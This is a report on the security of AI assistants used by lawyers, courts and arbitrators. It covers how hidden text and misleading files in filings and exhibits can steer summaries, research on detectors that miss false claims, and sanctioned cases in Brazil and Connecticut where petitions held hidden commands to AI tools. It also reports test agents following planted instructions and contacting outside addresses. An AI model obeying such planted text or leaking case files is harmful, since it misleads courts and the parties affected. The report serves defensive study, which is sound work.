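# Security of AI assistants in confidential legal disputes

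## Who puts confidential case material into AI assistants, and who could exploit it?

Lawyers, judges and arbitrators now give case documents to AI assistants, which are products that use a language model to read, search, summarise or draft from a file. A law firm may use one to review 200,000 pages from the other side. Some judges, arbitrators and mediators have their own assistants (decision-makers' tools), which summarise what both sides have filed. An outside company, the provider, usually runs the assistant or its underlying model. Using assistants in legal disputes can be risky because the documents are often secret, and some come from a person who would benefit if the assistant got them wrong.

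Arbitrators have accepted machine-led document review for years, according to Mondaq's *Practical realities of AI in international IP arbitration*, and generative tools came later. Cameron's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated* (2026) cites an American Bar Association survey of more than 2,800 people, which found that 31% of lawyers used generative AI in 2025, up from 27% a year earlier. A February slide deck from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit body that administers arbitrations, states that parties and their lawyers already use AI widely and that the open question is governance (AAA-ICDR, *Practical Exposure to AI*, 2026). In the survey behind Baker McKenzie's *The Future of International Arbitration 2026* (2026), 600 senior legal and risk professionals ranked technology and data security as a top challenge for arbitration, followed by rising cost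 and delay, which push people towards AI tools.

### Secrets handed to an opponent

In arbitration, one or more private arbitrators decide the dispute, and their award binds the parties. Arbitration usually carries strict duties of confidentiality, as the law firm Blakes notes in *From Algorithms to Awards* (2026). A mediator cannot impose a decision and tries to help the parties settle, often by talking to each side alone. One company may tell the mediator the lowest sum it would accept, on the understanding that the other company never hears it.

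Lawsuits, by contrast, are mostly open to the public, so a party that wants secrecy has to ask for it. A judge can seal a filing, which keeps it out of the public record, or issue a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material disclosed in the case and how they may use it. The strictest protective orders let the opposing lawyers read a document but bar their client from seeing it.

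All of these proceedings are adversarial. Each side has to give documents to the people with the most to gain from misusing them.

### The path of one exhibit

In a hypothetical case, a contractor claims payment from a hospital owner for eight months of delay. The owner's files contain an internal memo about who ordered a late design change, and the tribunal orders the owner to produce it.

| Where the memo is | Who can read it | Who can alter it |
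|---|---|---|
| The owner's own files | Staff, IT administrators, any office assistant connected to the files | The author and anyone with editing rights |
| The owner's lawyers | The legal team and the provider of its assistant | The lawyers, who black out passages the opponent has no right to see |
| A document-review vendor | The vendor's reviewers and administrators, its hosting company, the provider of any model it uses | The vendor, which converts, numbers and packages the files |
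| The contractor's side | Lawyers, experts, their own vendor and provider; the contractor's staff only if the confidentiality terms allow | Whoever prepares the exhibit bundle, with its excerpts and translations |
| The tribunal | The arbitrators, any secretary, staff of the arbitral institution, the provider of the decision-maker's tool | Administrators of the filing platform |

By the end, the memo may have gone through four or five assistants, bought by different people under different contracts. The memo's owner chose only some of the suppliers and may not know who the others are. The law firm Pinsent Masons therefore suggests that businesses consider asking the tribunal early to limit the uploading of party material to third-party tools.

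Lawyers have a decent way to detect tampering after they collect a file. They can compute a digital fingerprint of the file at collection, and any later change will produce a different fingerprint. A matching fingerprint shows only that the file hasn't changed since then, so it can't reveal whether someone working for the file's owner altered it earlier or whether it contains text meant for a machine.

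### How an assistant reads

A language model works on text, so the assistant first converts each file into text, a step called ingestion. The files include emails, spreadsheets, word-processor documents and scans, where recognition software guesses the letters from an image. Ingestion can lose material by accident, such as a table's columns or a handwritten note in the margin. It can also pick up hidden text, which is in the file but not visible to a person viewing it on screen.

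The model receives the provider's standing instructions, the lawyer's question, earlier parts of the conversation and the text of the documents as one long stream. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to put the operator's instructions above anything in a document. Training makes this behavior likely but does not guarantee it. A language model has no strict barrier between what it should obey and what it should only read, whereas a well-built database keeps a customer's name from ever running as a command. Prompt injection exploits the lack of such a barrier, using text that makes a model follow an instruction its operator did not give.

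A big case has more documents than the model can read at once, so the assistant cuts them into passages and indexes them, commonly by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the lawyer asks who ordered the design change, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and gives them to the model, a process called retrieval. The model might answer from twenty passages out of a hundred thousand, and if the memo is not among the twenty, the answer will read as though the memo did not exist.

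Retrieval can also leak material from one matter (a single case or client engagement) into another. If a firm keeps several matters in one index, the software has to filter passages by permission before they reach the model, because the model cannot reliably detect on its own that a passage belongs to a different client.

An AI assistant can save conversations, uploaded files and notes about a user, and its software can add them to the model's input weeks later. These records are stored outside the model, which does not itself change when it reads a document. This memory is useful to a lawyer with one case, but for an arbitrator with twelve it creates a risk that material from one case will enter the work on another. Whether a provider may also train future models on customers' documents depends on the contract.

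Many assistants can open folders, fetch web pages, edit drafts or send emails as well as answer questions. The model writes a request in a fixed format and ordinary software carries it out, normally with the user's own access rights. Besides giving wrong answers, an assistant that can send email could send the case file to someone with no right to it, which security specialists call exfiltration.

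### What needs protecting, and from whom

Lawyers and judges have to read even the documents they trust least, so the usual office security advice to be wary of files from people you don't trust is useless in a legal dispute. A lawyer who refused to open the opponent's documents would be failing the client, and a judge who refused to read one side's filings would be denying that side a hearing.

Unlike a colleague, the opponent also has a reason to want its documents misread. If the contractor's assistant wrongly reports that nothing in the owner's files concerns the design change, the owner may save millions. The tribunal's tool may also hold both companies' secrets, so a fault there could show the contractor the owner's pricing, or the reverse. Mediators are in the most delicate position, because a mediator who uses one assistant for the whole case has given it both sides' settlement figures,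 and neither side may see the other's.

An AI assistant used in a legal dispute must keep case material secret from the public and the opponent, and must not leak it between unrelated matters. It is just as important that its reports match what the documents contain, including the inconvenient parts. The assistant should also treat both sides equally, a requirement that is easier to overlook. It could summarise every document accurately and still give one side's case three pages and the other's a paragraph, or process one party's clean digital files well and the other's old scans badly. Arbitration law in most countries requires equal treatment, and a losing party can ask a court to set an award aside for lack of it.

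A party to the dispute has the best opportunity to attack. Its staff have the documents before anyone else, and they may act without telling their lawyers. The lawyers write the petitions and briefs that a decision-maker's AI tool is most certain to read. The risk of losing their licence deters most lawyers, but a Brazilian labour court has already found hidden instructions to an AI in a petition.

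Outsiders such as competitors or hostile governments have a harder time because they cannot file anything in the case, but they can try to break into a vendor or send one of the companies an email that later ends up in evidence. An insider at a provider or vendor doesn't need to plant a document, because an administrator with broad access may be able to read many clients' matters directly. Carelessness can do the same harm as an attack, since a badly set permission can show the owner's memo to the contractor without anyone intending it.

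### Tools that judges and arbitrators use

Brazil's courts offer the best-documented examples. The regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul (TRT-4) developed a tool called Galileu, which the national council for the labour courts then adopted for the whole country. Galileu extracts information from filings, summarises documents and drafts supporting text for decisions, while the judge supervises and settles the final version. According to a TRT-4 notice, the court has offered a Galileu course with 400 places for its appeal-level judges, assistants and interns. TRT-14, another regional court, surveyed the labour courts and counted 26 AI initiatives, 14 of them generative and most still in development.

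The minutes of a May meeting, TRT-4's *Ata de reunião Subcomitê de Governança de Inteligência Artificial* (2026), class Galileu as low risk under national rules. The subcommittee classed three assistants that are more open-ended as high risk: the labour courts' Chat-JT and Google's Gemini and NotebookLM. For Chat-JT, it cited the free-form conversational interface. Its list of high-risk uses includes weighing evidence and applying the law to particular facts. These classes reflect what a judge might do with a tool's output, not how much hostile text the tool takes in. Galileu is well exposed to such text because litigants write the petitions it processes. Galileu flagged the hidden instructions in the Brazilian petition, according to the court's statement, reprinted in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu*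 (2026).

STJ Logos serves the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law outside the constitution. It arranges a case file into its main documents, writes reports and summaries, and picks out the passages that bear on whether the court should admit an appeal. Its builders used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Staff completed 32 training classes for judges' chambers in May and June 2026, and the court's technology committee has asked for proposals to use Logos in other departments, according to its August minutes, STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026). January's minutes, STJ's *Ata da Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação* (2026), mention a plan to enlarge a document base to about 30 million items to improve software's suggestions for analysing and grouping cases. If that base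 takes in sealed cases, their secrecy will depend on the permission filter described above.

The AAA's AI Arbitrator goes further and drafts the decision itself. According to the launch statement from AAA-ICDR (2025), the association opened it on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and trained it on its own past construction awards. Both parties must opt in. American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process. Each party submits its position, evidence and legal authorities, and the tool summarises them for the party to check or correct. The tool then produces a timeline and summaries of the whole case, on which the parties can comment. Next, it analyses the key issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the work, revises it as needed and issues the final version.

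The parties can catch a bad summary of their own case, but they never see the issue analyses or the draft award. Only the human arbitrator can catch errors the tool makes when weighing one side against the other.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator appears to have had little use. It had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Many lawyers were reluctant to go first, Simson (2026) reported that month in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*. The association expected to extend the tool to other disputes later in 2026, but its June description, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, covers only construction cases and gives no count of cases or awards. With so little evidence of use, the association's claims about speed deserve some caution. Its page cites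 "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution, while the figures in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 30–45 days instead of 60–75, would mean a cut of 40% or more.

Most arbitrators who use AI probably use more ordinary tools. At the start of 2025 the AAA confirmed that its arbitrators and mediators would get Clearbrief, a commercial product that searches and summarises evidence and builds timelines, according to Pinsent Masons. The best survey figure comes from late 2024, when Harry Katz of Cornell and Mark Gough of Penn State surveyed about 600 members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, a body of labour arbitrators. Of the 219 who replied, 13% used AI in their work as neutrals, most often ChatGPT, Cameron reports. That figure is probably too low for arbitrators in general by late 2026, because the data are two years old and the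 academy's members average well over 70 years of age. Arbitrators may also under-report their use. When Cameron asked 15 arbitrators in Southern California, only one "was willing to admit" to using AI in cases. A newer figure may come from the International Chamber of Commerce, whose arbitration commission has launched a survey of how people use AI in disputes, according to the law firm CMS.

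## How can text planted in evidence change what an assistant reports?

An AI assistant works from the text extracted from an exhibit during ingestion, which can differ from what a lawyer sees when opening the same exhibit. A party that prepares its own exhibits can exploit this difference.

### Text that only the software picks up

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) reports that PyPDF and PDFMiner, two programs that extract text from PDFs, recover the text stored in a file without checking whether a person could see it. The study covered 25 kinds of mismatch between page and extracted text, and the programs it compared gave inconsistent results on every one. Two law firms could therefore load the same exhibit and get different text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) argues that the software's version of a file may matter more for security than the version the user sees, because the software's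 version determines what reaches the model. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence AI Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) briefly warns judges in England and Wales about "white text", which people cannot see but computers can detect.

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have the same problem in more places. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) examined ten widely used extraction programs and found 19 places in a file where at least one program picked up content a person cannot see, and 12 where at least one dropped content a person can see. Li then made misleading files that contained no instructions and gave them to eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 64% of 400 trials, the product repeated the misleading version without mentioning any discrepancy. No product resisted every type of file.

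Failure rates depended heavily on the software between the file and the model. Claude's chat assistant failed in 80% of trials, but Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, failed in only 24%, because it tended to unpack the file and inspect the parts. A law firm therefore can't judge a product's safety by which model it uses. Li designed these files to mislead, so the 64% doesn't show how often real exhibits mislead. But some mismatches are innocent. Of the ordinary spreadsheets Li checked, 7% used formats that display a different value from the one stored.

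### The opponent's words in the same stream

The model receives the opponent's words and the lawyer's question in the same stream of text, with no strict barrier between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is hard to fix because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C thinks the flaw may never go away completely and calls models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a system that someone with fewer powers can trick into using its wider powers on their behalf. The lawyer's assistant is at risk of this because it can access the client's whole file, which the opponent cannot, and also reads what the opponent wrote.

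Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types into the assistant, as when a member of the public tries to make a court's chatbot reveal its internal instructions. In indirect injection, an attacker without access to the assistant puts the text into something it will process later. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, knowing that the employer uses a model to screen applications. In legal disputes the risk is mostly indirect injection, because the opponent can't log in to the other side's assistant but can send thousands of pages for it to process. If those pages contain an injection, a lawyer can trigger it unknowingly by asking the assistant an ordinary question.

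Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts, has listed where planted text may sit. The list is in a technical note to those courts, Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026). It includes:

- the body of a petition, or an attached document
- hidden text, comments and invisible layers
- metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file
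- images that recognition software converts to text
- the store of documents that an assistant searches during retrieval

Text planted in a search store can reach the most people, because it may appear in answers to people who have never opened the document it came from. An attacker may not need to hide text planted in the body of a petition if the petition is so long that nobody reads every page.

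Ben Ammar and Shearman (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection* that witnesses and clients may use their own AI tools to summarise or translate material before a lawyer gets it. If one of those tools followed a planted instruction, the lawyer receives an ordinary-looking document that is already distorted, and searching it for hidden text would find nothing.

### Leaked secrets and steered answers

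The CNJ divides the risks into two groups. The first is disclosure of protected data, such as passwords, sealed information or the assistant's internal instructions. The second is hijacked behaviour, where the attacker tries to make the assistant do its job badly, for example by distorting a summary, leaving out a relevant argument, favouring one side's position, changing a case's priority or inventing a conclusion.

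Ordinary software can catch many disclosures before an answer reaches the user by searching it for items listed in advance, such as an access key or the name of a protected witness. Nobody can write such a list for hijacked behaviour, because every sentence in a steered summary may be acceptable. The CNJ warns that a summary can look formally impartial and still be contaminated by a hidden instruction. The wording may be neutral while the instruction affects which points the summary includes and how much space each one gets. To notice this, readers would need to know what the summary should have contained, and most people ask for a summary because they haven't read the document.

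Brazilian authorities differ on how much human review can do about this. In May, CIJMG, a body that advises judges in the state of Minas Gerais, recommended in *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) that chambers staff critically read and fully validate whatever the AI produces. It wrote that this neutralises injections that get past the technical filters. In its note a month later, the CNJ warned that review can become a formality in busy courts unless the reviewer can see the sources, the system's logs and any suspicious passages. The CNJ has the better argument, since a judge who reads only the generated text cannot notice what is missing from it.

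### False statements without an instruction

An attacker can also plant false information without including an instruction, which is called content manipulation. Forged documents are much older than AI, but a model may accept claims that a person would question. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, studied the problem in digital forensics, where investigators examine phones and computers seized from suspects. Like a lawyer reviewing an opponent's documents, the examiner must closely read what an adversary may have written.

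The paper sorts attacks on evidence into five techniques. The examples below apply them to the hypothetical dispute between the hospital owner and its contractor.

| Technique | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The evidence disappears before anyone examines it | The owner deletes the memo about the design change |
| Hiding | The evidence is there, but the reader does not find it | The memo is a scan that the assistant cannot read |
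| Obstruction | The reader finds the evidence but cannot process all of it | The memo is in a set of files too large for the assistant |
| Modification | The reader processes evidence that is false or misleading | A forged site diary blames the contractor for the delay |
| Injection | The evidence acts on the reader as an instruction | Text in an exhibit makes the assistant ignore the memo |

The first four come from older work on how suspects frustrate investigators, and only injection is new with language models. Content manipulation corresponds to modification. The "reader" can be a person, a model or an ordinary program, and the same text may belong in different rows for different readers. A person who reads that a file is irrelevant will treat the statement as a claim to check, while a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. Breitinger and colleagues call it a "perception gap"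 when people, programs and models perceive the same evidence differently.

The researchers ran three demonstrations on invented evidence, using an AI agent (a model that can operate other software) built on a small version of Google's Gemma 4. In the first, a disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming they showed triceratopses. When the examiner asked whether the case contained any rhino pictures, the agent answered no and cited the note. The agent couldn't see the photographs because the connecting software passed it only text. The researchers later gave two models access to the images, and one of them changed its answer and pointed out the contradiction.

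The other two demonstrations used planted instructions. One made the agent save a false fault report on the examiner's computer, and the other made it contact an outside address, which could tip off a suspect. In the second, the model considered that the instructions might be an attack but followed them anyway.

These results show that planted text can change what an assistant reports, but not how often it does. Each demonstration was a single run on a small model, the attacks worked less often on larger models, and in other runs the agent never opened the planted note. The rhino note contained both a false claim and an instruction, so it isn't clear which changed the answer.

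Li isolated the effect of false content by giving GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 extracted text that was wrong or incomplete but contained no instructions. In four scenarios, all three models gave the misleading answer in ten out of ten trials, and they answered correctly every time when the text was clean. In one scenario, a total that a person would see as $1,000 reached the models as 1,000,000. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, which the extraction had also inflated, and concluded that it was right.

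Breitinger and colleagues cite a more reassuring 2026 study by Thornton, in which planted comments claiming that computer code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight models reviewing it. This is probably because those models could check the code itself, whereas Li's models had only the altered text. If so, a tribunal's tool should be harder to fool when it receives both sides' evidence on a point together. A lawyer's assistant that reviews only the opponent's documents will often have nothing to compare them with.

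Detectors for prompt injection tend to miss false statements because they look for signs of an instruction. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a known task along with the suspect document and flags the document if it diverts the model from that task. It would not flag a forged date in a site diary. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) tested eleven detectors on commercial contracts, some of which contained planted claims that could mislead a reviewer without giving an order. None of the detectors could reliably distinguish these claims from harmless additions. Two flagged the claims but also flagged more than 90% of clean contracts.

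In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) measured a similar weakness in a defence that finds and removes suspicious text. They tested AI agents on office, software and marketplace tasks, including disputes where a buyer's evidence overstated the refund due. Attacks that gave the agent a new goal succeeded 15.0% of the time without the defence and 2.4% with it. The defence helped less against attacks that misstated a fact, whose success rate fell from 18.6% to 12.1%, and attacks that gave a false explanation of a record, whose rate fell from 12.4% to 9.5%. The five models tested are well behind today's best, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. In every test case, the agent also had access to a record that settled the question, which a real dispute may lack.

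Lawsuits are full of statements that one side considers false, so an assistant can't treat each of them as an attack. Zhang and colleagues identify attacks by asking which source has authority on the point in question. A buyer has authority on why the buyer wants a refund, but the platform's order record determines how much is due. If a buyer's evidence misstates the amount, they count this as prompt injection even if the evidence contains no instruction, though most researchers use that term more narrowly. By the same reasoning, the contractor's pleading has authority on what the contractor argues, but not on what the contract requires. An assistant may properly report that "the contractor says the owner ordered the change in March", but leaving out "the contractor says" would present an allegation as fact.

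Heimann and colleagues recommend dealing with plain false statements by checking each answer against the passage it cites. This catches an assistant that misreports its source, but it doesn't help when the source is false. If the summary cites a forged site diary, a lawyer who checks the diary will find the same claim. Exposing the forgery requires independent evidence, such as emails from the same week.

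### A summary with one defence missing

Checking citations also doesn't catch what the assistant leaves out. Suppose the hospital owner files a 60-page defence with three arguments: the contractor caused most of the delay, the contract rules out payment for short delays, and the contractor brought its claim after the legal deadline. The third argument is called a limitation defence. If it succeeds, the contractor gets nothing, however good the rest of its case is.

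The arbitrator asks an assistant to summarise the owner's defence. The contractor's exhibits contain text that steers the assistant away from the deadline. This text can affect the summary of the owner's document because the assistant has both sides' files in its input.

The arbitrator gets a clear one-page summary that explains the first two arguments fairly and cites a dozen paragraphs. The arbitrator checks all twelve references and finds them correct. But the summary omits the limitation defence, which is in paragraphs 112 to 118, and no reference leads there because each one supports a sentence in the summary. The arbitrator could then write an award that never decides the limitation defence.

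The same summary could also result from an accident. One of Li's test files was a manual with a safety limit in a part of the page that some extraction programs skip. The product left out the limit in 58% of trials, and a summary with that omission can still be correct in every sentence. Retrieval might also miss the paragraphs, or the model might give them little weight. The CIJMG note separates careless AI errors from deliberate manipulation because the law treats them differently, but the arbitrator can't tell from the summary which one happened.

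If the paragraphs reached the model, asking directly whether the owner raises a limitation defence may get the assistant to report them. If ingestion dropped them, the assistant may well report that the owner raised no such defence. When Li's three models received the manual's text without the safety limit, they reported that the manual did not state one.

A more dependable check is to go through the headings in the owner's document and look for each argument in the summary. The CNJ recommends giving summaries fixed fields, such as the main facts, the arguments each side relies on and the points in dispute, preferably with page references. This makes the comparison easier, but a field that lists two defences doesn't show that a third was left out. The owner would notice the omission immediately if it saw the summary. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator lets each party check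 the summary, but an arbitrator who uses an assistant privately does not.

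## What has been found in real court filings?

In 2025 Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned judges who summarise briefs with generative AI that white text on a white page can escape their notice and still reach the tool. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* recalled the warning a year later, after a litigant in Connecticut had tried this. Before the Connecticut case, most stories about AI in court filings were about citations to cases that a model had invented. An opponent can expose an invented case by looking it up, but won't check hidden text without first noticing it.

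The state court of Rondônia, in western Brazil, gave a similar warning in a technical note the same year. The note described ways of hiding text and recommended detailed logs, security tests before a court adopts a system, and human review of the output. Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the bar association in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, mentions the note in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*. The article describes a May 2026 judgment as Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

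### A wage claim in Parauapebas

A worker in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, asked the local labour court to recognise an employment relationship and award severance pay, overtime and hazard pay, in a claim worth R$842,500.87. The worker's two lawyers filed a petition containing a line of white text on a white background, with instructions for any AI to contest the petition only superficially and leave its documents unchallenged.

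On 12 May the judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250, which is half the legal maximum. They owe the fine jointly to the federal government. The judge also reported them to the state bar and to the office that oversees conduct in the regional labour courts. The worker was not fined, and won part of the claim because the employer had never answered it.

Galileu, the labour courts' AI assistant, flagged the hidden text. According to the court notice that AI Incident Database reprinted, it showed the user a prominent alert with the technical details and excluded the text from its own processing. It did not suggest what to do about the lawyers. The judge examined the passage before acting and, according to Sagin, changed the font colour to make it visible. The court that issued the notice also developed Galileu, so it has an interest in describing the system favourably,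 but Sagin also reports that the judgment mentions Galileu.

Commentators disagree about whose assistant the lawyers were targeting. *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), by the American law firm Mintz, treats the text as an attack on the court's tools. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), by the Brazilian firm Elias, Matias Advogados, treats it as an attempt to make an assistant write a weak defence. Sagin thinks it could have worked on an assistant used by the employer, the employer's lawyer or the court.

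The wording supports the Brazilian firm. In Brazilian procedure, the defendant, not the judge, "contests" a petition by filing a formal answer, and challenges the claimant's documents. The lawyers probably expected their opponent to upload the petition to an assistant and ask for a draft answer, and Galileu found the text because the court processes the same petition. The passages Sagin quotes from the judgment don't depend on who the target was. The judge wrote that the attempt to manipulate the justice system was complete once the document containing the command was filed, regardless of its effect.

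According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the employer never filed a response or came to the hearing, so there was no draft answer for the text to spoil. If the employer's lawyer had used an unprotected assistant and the court had not had Galileu, the judge could have received a weak defence and had no reason to question why it was weak.

### A motion read on paper in Connecticut

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a case in Connecticut's Superior Court, Matthew Elliott, who was suing without a lawyer, filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default", which asked for a ruling against the other side for a procedural failure. A court clerk had already turned him down. Hidden text in the motion told any AI to agree with Elliott and to treat the clerk's ruling as a mistake to correct, according to an account quoted in Security Affairs' *Invisible AI Prompts Trigger Court Sanctions*.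 A second filing the same day had a shorter version of the text. There was no AI for the text to deceive. The law firm Ifrah Law dates the motion to 24 July 2026.

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reviewing the filings on paper. The decision, as quoted in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), describes text formatted to be invisible to a human reader but "fully legible" to software.

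Brendan Palfreyman, a lawyer who studies AI and the law, spotted the filings in this case. The news site 404 Media then downloaded them from the Connecticut courts' public website and found the hidden text.

Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings. Spader worked from a printed copy and denied the motion on its merits, according to the security company JetStream's *AI Advisory*. He also warned Elliott not to conceal text. Elliott kept hiding text in filings made before a hearing about his conduct, though the new text consisted of jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

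When the judge asked for an explanation, Elliott said he believed the court was using AI to make decisions and wanted to "audit" it as a concerned citizen, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Spader was not persuaded. The excuse fits the later jokes better than the original text, since an audit would not have required asking for a ruling in Elliott's favour.

Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that on 6 August Spader revoked Elliott's right to file electronically. The penalty is practical because white text disappears when someone prints it. Bush and Gray think this was the first American decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. Spader said, "That the attempt failed to strike a target does not excuse its impropriety." Schlegel later commented on the case, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, summarises his point as being that the filing was designed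 to carry one message for the judge and a different one for the machine.

### Cases in Brazil's highest courts

Brazil's highest constitutional court, the Supreme Federal Court (STF), found its first case of hidden text in a filing in September. A court in Minas Gerais had annulled a public employee's appointment after ruling that officials had filled posts in the wrong order, and her lawyer appealed to the STF. One of the lawyer's filings contained hidden text in two places. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the newspaper Gazeta do Povo confirmed this. The two passages were identical. The text, which ran to more than 400 words, argued for the appeal and suggested how the court should rule.

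This prompt injection was unusual because most of it was argument. Lawyers may put 400 words of one-sided argument in any appeal, and the other side can answer them. The lawyer hid these words, which gave any summarising tool additional argument for one side without the opponent's knowledge.

A tool built by the STF's technology staff to find malicious interference detected the text, according to iG (2026). The staff alerted the office of Justice Cristiano Zanin. The lawyer admitted the tactic, took personal responsibility and said his client knew nothing about it. He said he had acted out of distress that the lower courts had not examined his argument. When online voting opened on 25 September, Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two monthly minimum wages, or R$3,242. The court also notified the bar and federal prosecutors, according to Justiça em Foco's *Supremo identifica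 uso de comandos ocultos para influenciar IA em processo* (2026).

Zanin said that he does not use AI in his analysis of cases. However, the STF has used a system called Victor since 2018 to sort this type of appeal by legal theme, according to Sagin. A justice who reads everything personally can therefore still depend on how software sorted the case.

Within a week, Moraes had fined another lawyer R$5,000, Pontes (2026) reported on 1 October in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*. The lawyer represents a defendant in the prosecutions over 8 January 2023, when a crowd stormed the seats of Brazil's government, congress and supreme court. The STF's system found a short instruction in the lawyer's petition telling GPT to reject commands, according to Ferreira Júnior's *Moraes multa advogado por incluir comando oculto em petição para burlar IA* (2026). The bar and federal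 prosecutors are looking into this case too. Meanwhile, Moraes ordered that the defendant's non-prosecution agreement, a deal with prosecutors that avoids a trial, be carried out immediately, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Moraes multa advogado por comando oculto em petição ao STF* (2026).

The lawyer says he did not know the text was there and has appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). Finding hidden text in a file doesn't prove who put it there. Lawyers reuse templates and share drafts, and they can easily copy hidden text by accident. The purpose is also less clear than in the other cases, because an assistant that obeyed the text might have refused to work on the petition, which would not obviously help the defence.

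The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) has found many more. RedeTV! reports that one petition, in a murder case, contained a request for any AI reading it to accept the defence's arguments. The matter is now with federal prosecutors and the bar association of the northeastern state of Paraíba. A June BBC report, *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026), had already mentioned cases in Paraíba, São Paulo and Pará, and the Paraíba one may be this same case.

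On 11 November the magazine Veja reported that the STJ had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. The article, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026), also quotes Justice Luis Felipe Salomão as saying that all the systems the court uses daily have barriers against this kind of fraud. Ten days earlier the television programme Fantástico had reported a total of 83 cases in Brazil, across state courts, the STJ and the STF.

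Five cases are public in enough detail to compare.

| Court and date (2026) | Who filed the text | Likely target | How it came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour court, Parauapebas, 12 May | Two lawyers for the worker | The employer's lawyer | Galileu's alert, then the judge's own check | Joint fine of about R$84,250; bar notified |
| Superior Court, Connecticut, 6 August | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Any AI the court might use | The judge noticed white space on paper | Loss of electronic filing |
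| STF, vote opened 25 September | A public employee's lawyer, who admitted it | Any AI summarising the appeal | The court's detection tool | Two votes for a fine of R$3,242; bar and prosecutors notified |
| STF, reported 1 October | A defence lawyer, who denies knowing of it | The court's AI, in the court's view | The court's system | R$5,000 fine, which the lawyer has appealed; bar and prosecutors notified |
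| STJ, reported 1 November | The defence in a murder case | Any AI reading the petition | Not reported | Referred to the bar and prosecutors |

The Parauapebas lawyers owe about 26 times the fine proposed in the first STF case, even though the employer's absence meant their text could not have worked. Most of the difference arises because the labour court set its fine as a percentage of a large claim, while the two STF justices started from the minimum wage.

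### What the cases can't show

The 40 filings at the STJ can't show how common the practice is without the number of filings the court checked. Forty would be a tiny share of the several hundred thousand cases the STJ receives each year, but a worrying 8% of a sample of 500. The figure of 83 doesn't give a rate either, and it can't be added to the 40, because it already includes cases from the STJ and because one case can contain several filings, as Elliott's did.

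The totals also depend on how thoroughly courts check for hidden text, because a court that doesn't screen for it automatically finds it only if someone happens to notice it. Writing after the Parauapebas judgment, Sagin thought that Brazilian courts' systems generally do not filter out hidden text automatically. The Mato Grosso state court's assistant, LexIA, loads case files into a commercial model. Sagin found from its public documentation, for example, that it was protected mainly by human review, logs, anonymised data and staff training.

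The jump from one punished case in May to 83 known cases by November could mean that more lawyers are trying this, that more courts are checking, or both. Publicity probably encourages both, since lawyers can learn the white-text trick from the same news reports that alert court staff to it. Brazil's prominence is ambiguous in the same way, and is little evidence that lawyers elsewhere are more honest. Its courts use AI assistants widely, so there are more of them to attack, and some courts now screen filings, so they are more likely to notice an attempt.

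The known attempts are also crude. They mostly used white or very small type, and several gave the AI a blunt order. A search for hidden commands would miss the misleading files Li tested that contained no instructions, as well as false statements in visible text.

All five texts were in petitions, motions or other filings written for a court, and none was in a piece of evidence. In a large commercial dispute, the opponent's assistant may process thousands of exhibits that no court system screens. A law firm that found planted text there might raise it privately with the other side, or use it to get a better settlement. Outsiders are even less likely to learn of planted text in arbitration, because the files are usually confidential. Reporters could download Elliott's motion from a public website, but they couldn't download an arbitration exhibit. Few public reports from arbitration would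 therefore be weak evidence that nobody plants text there.

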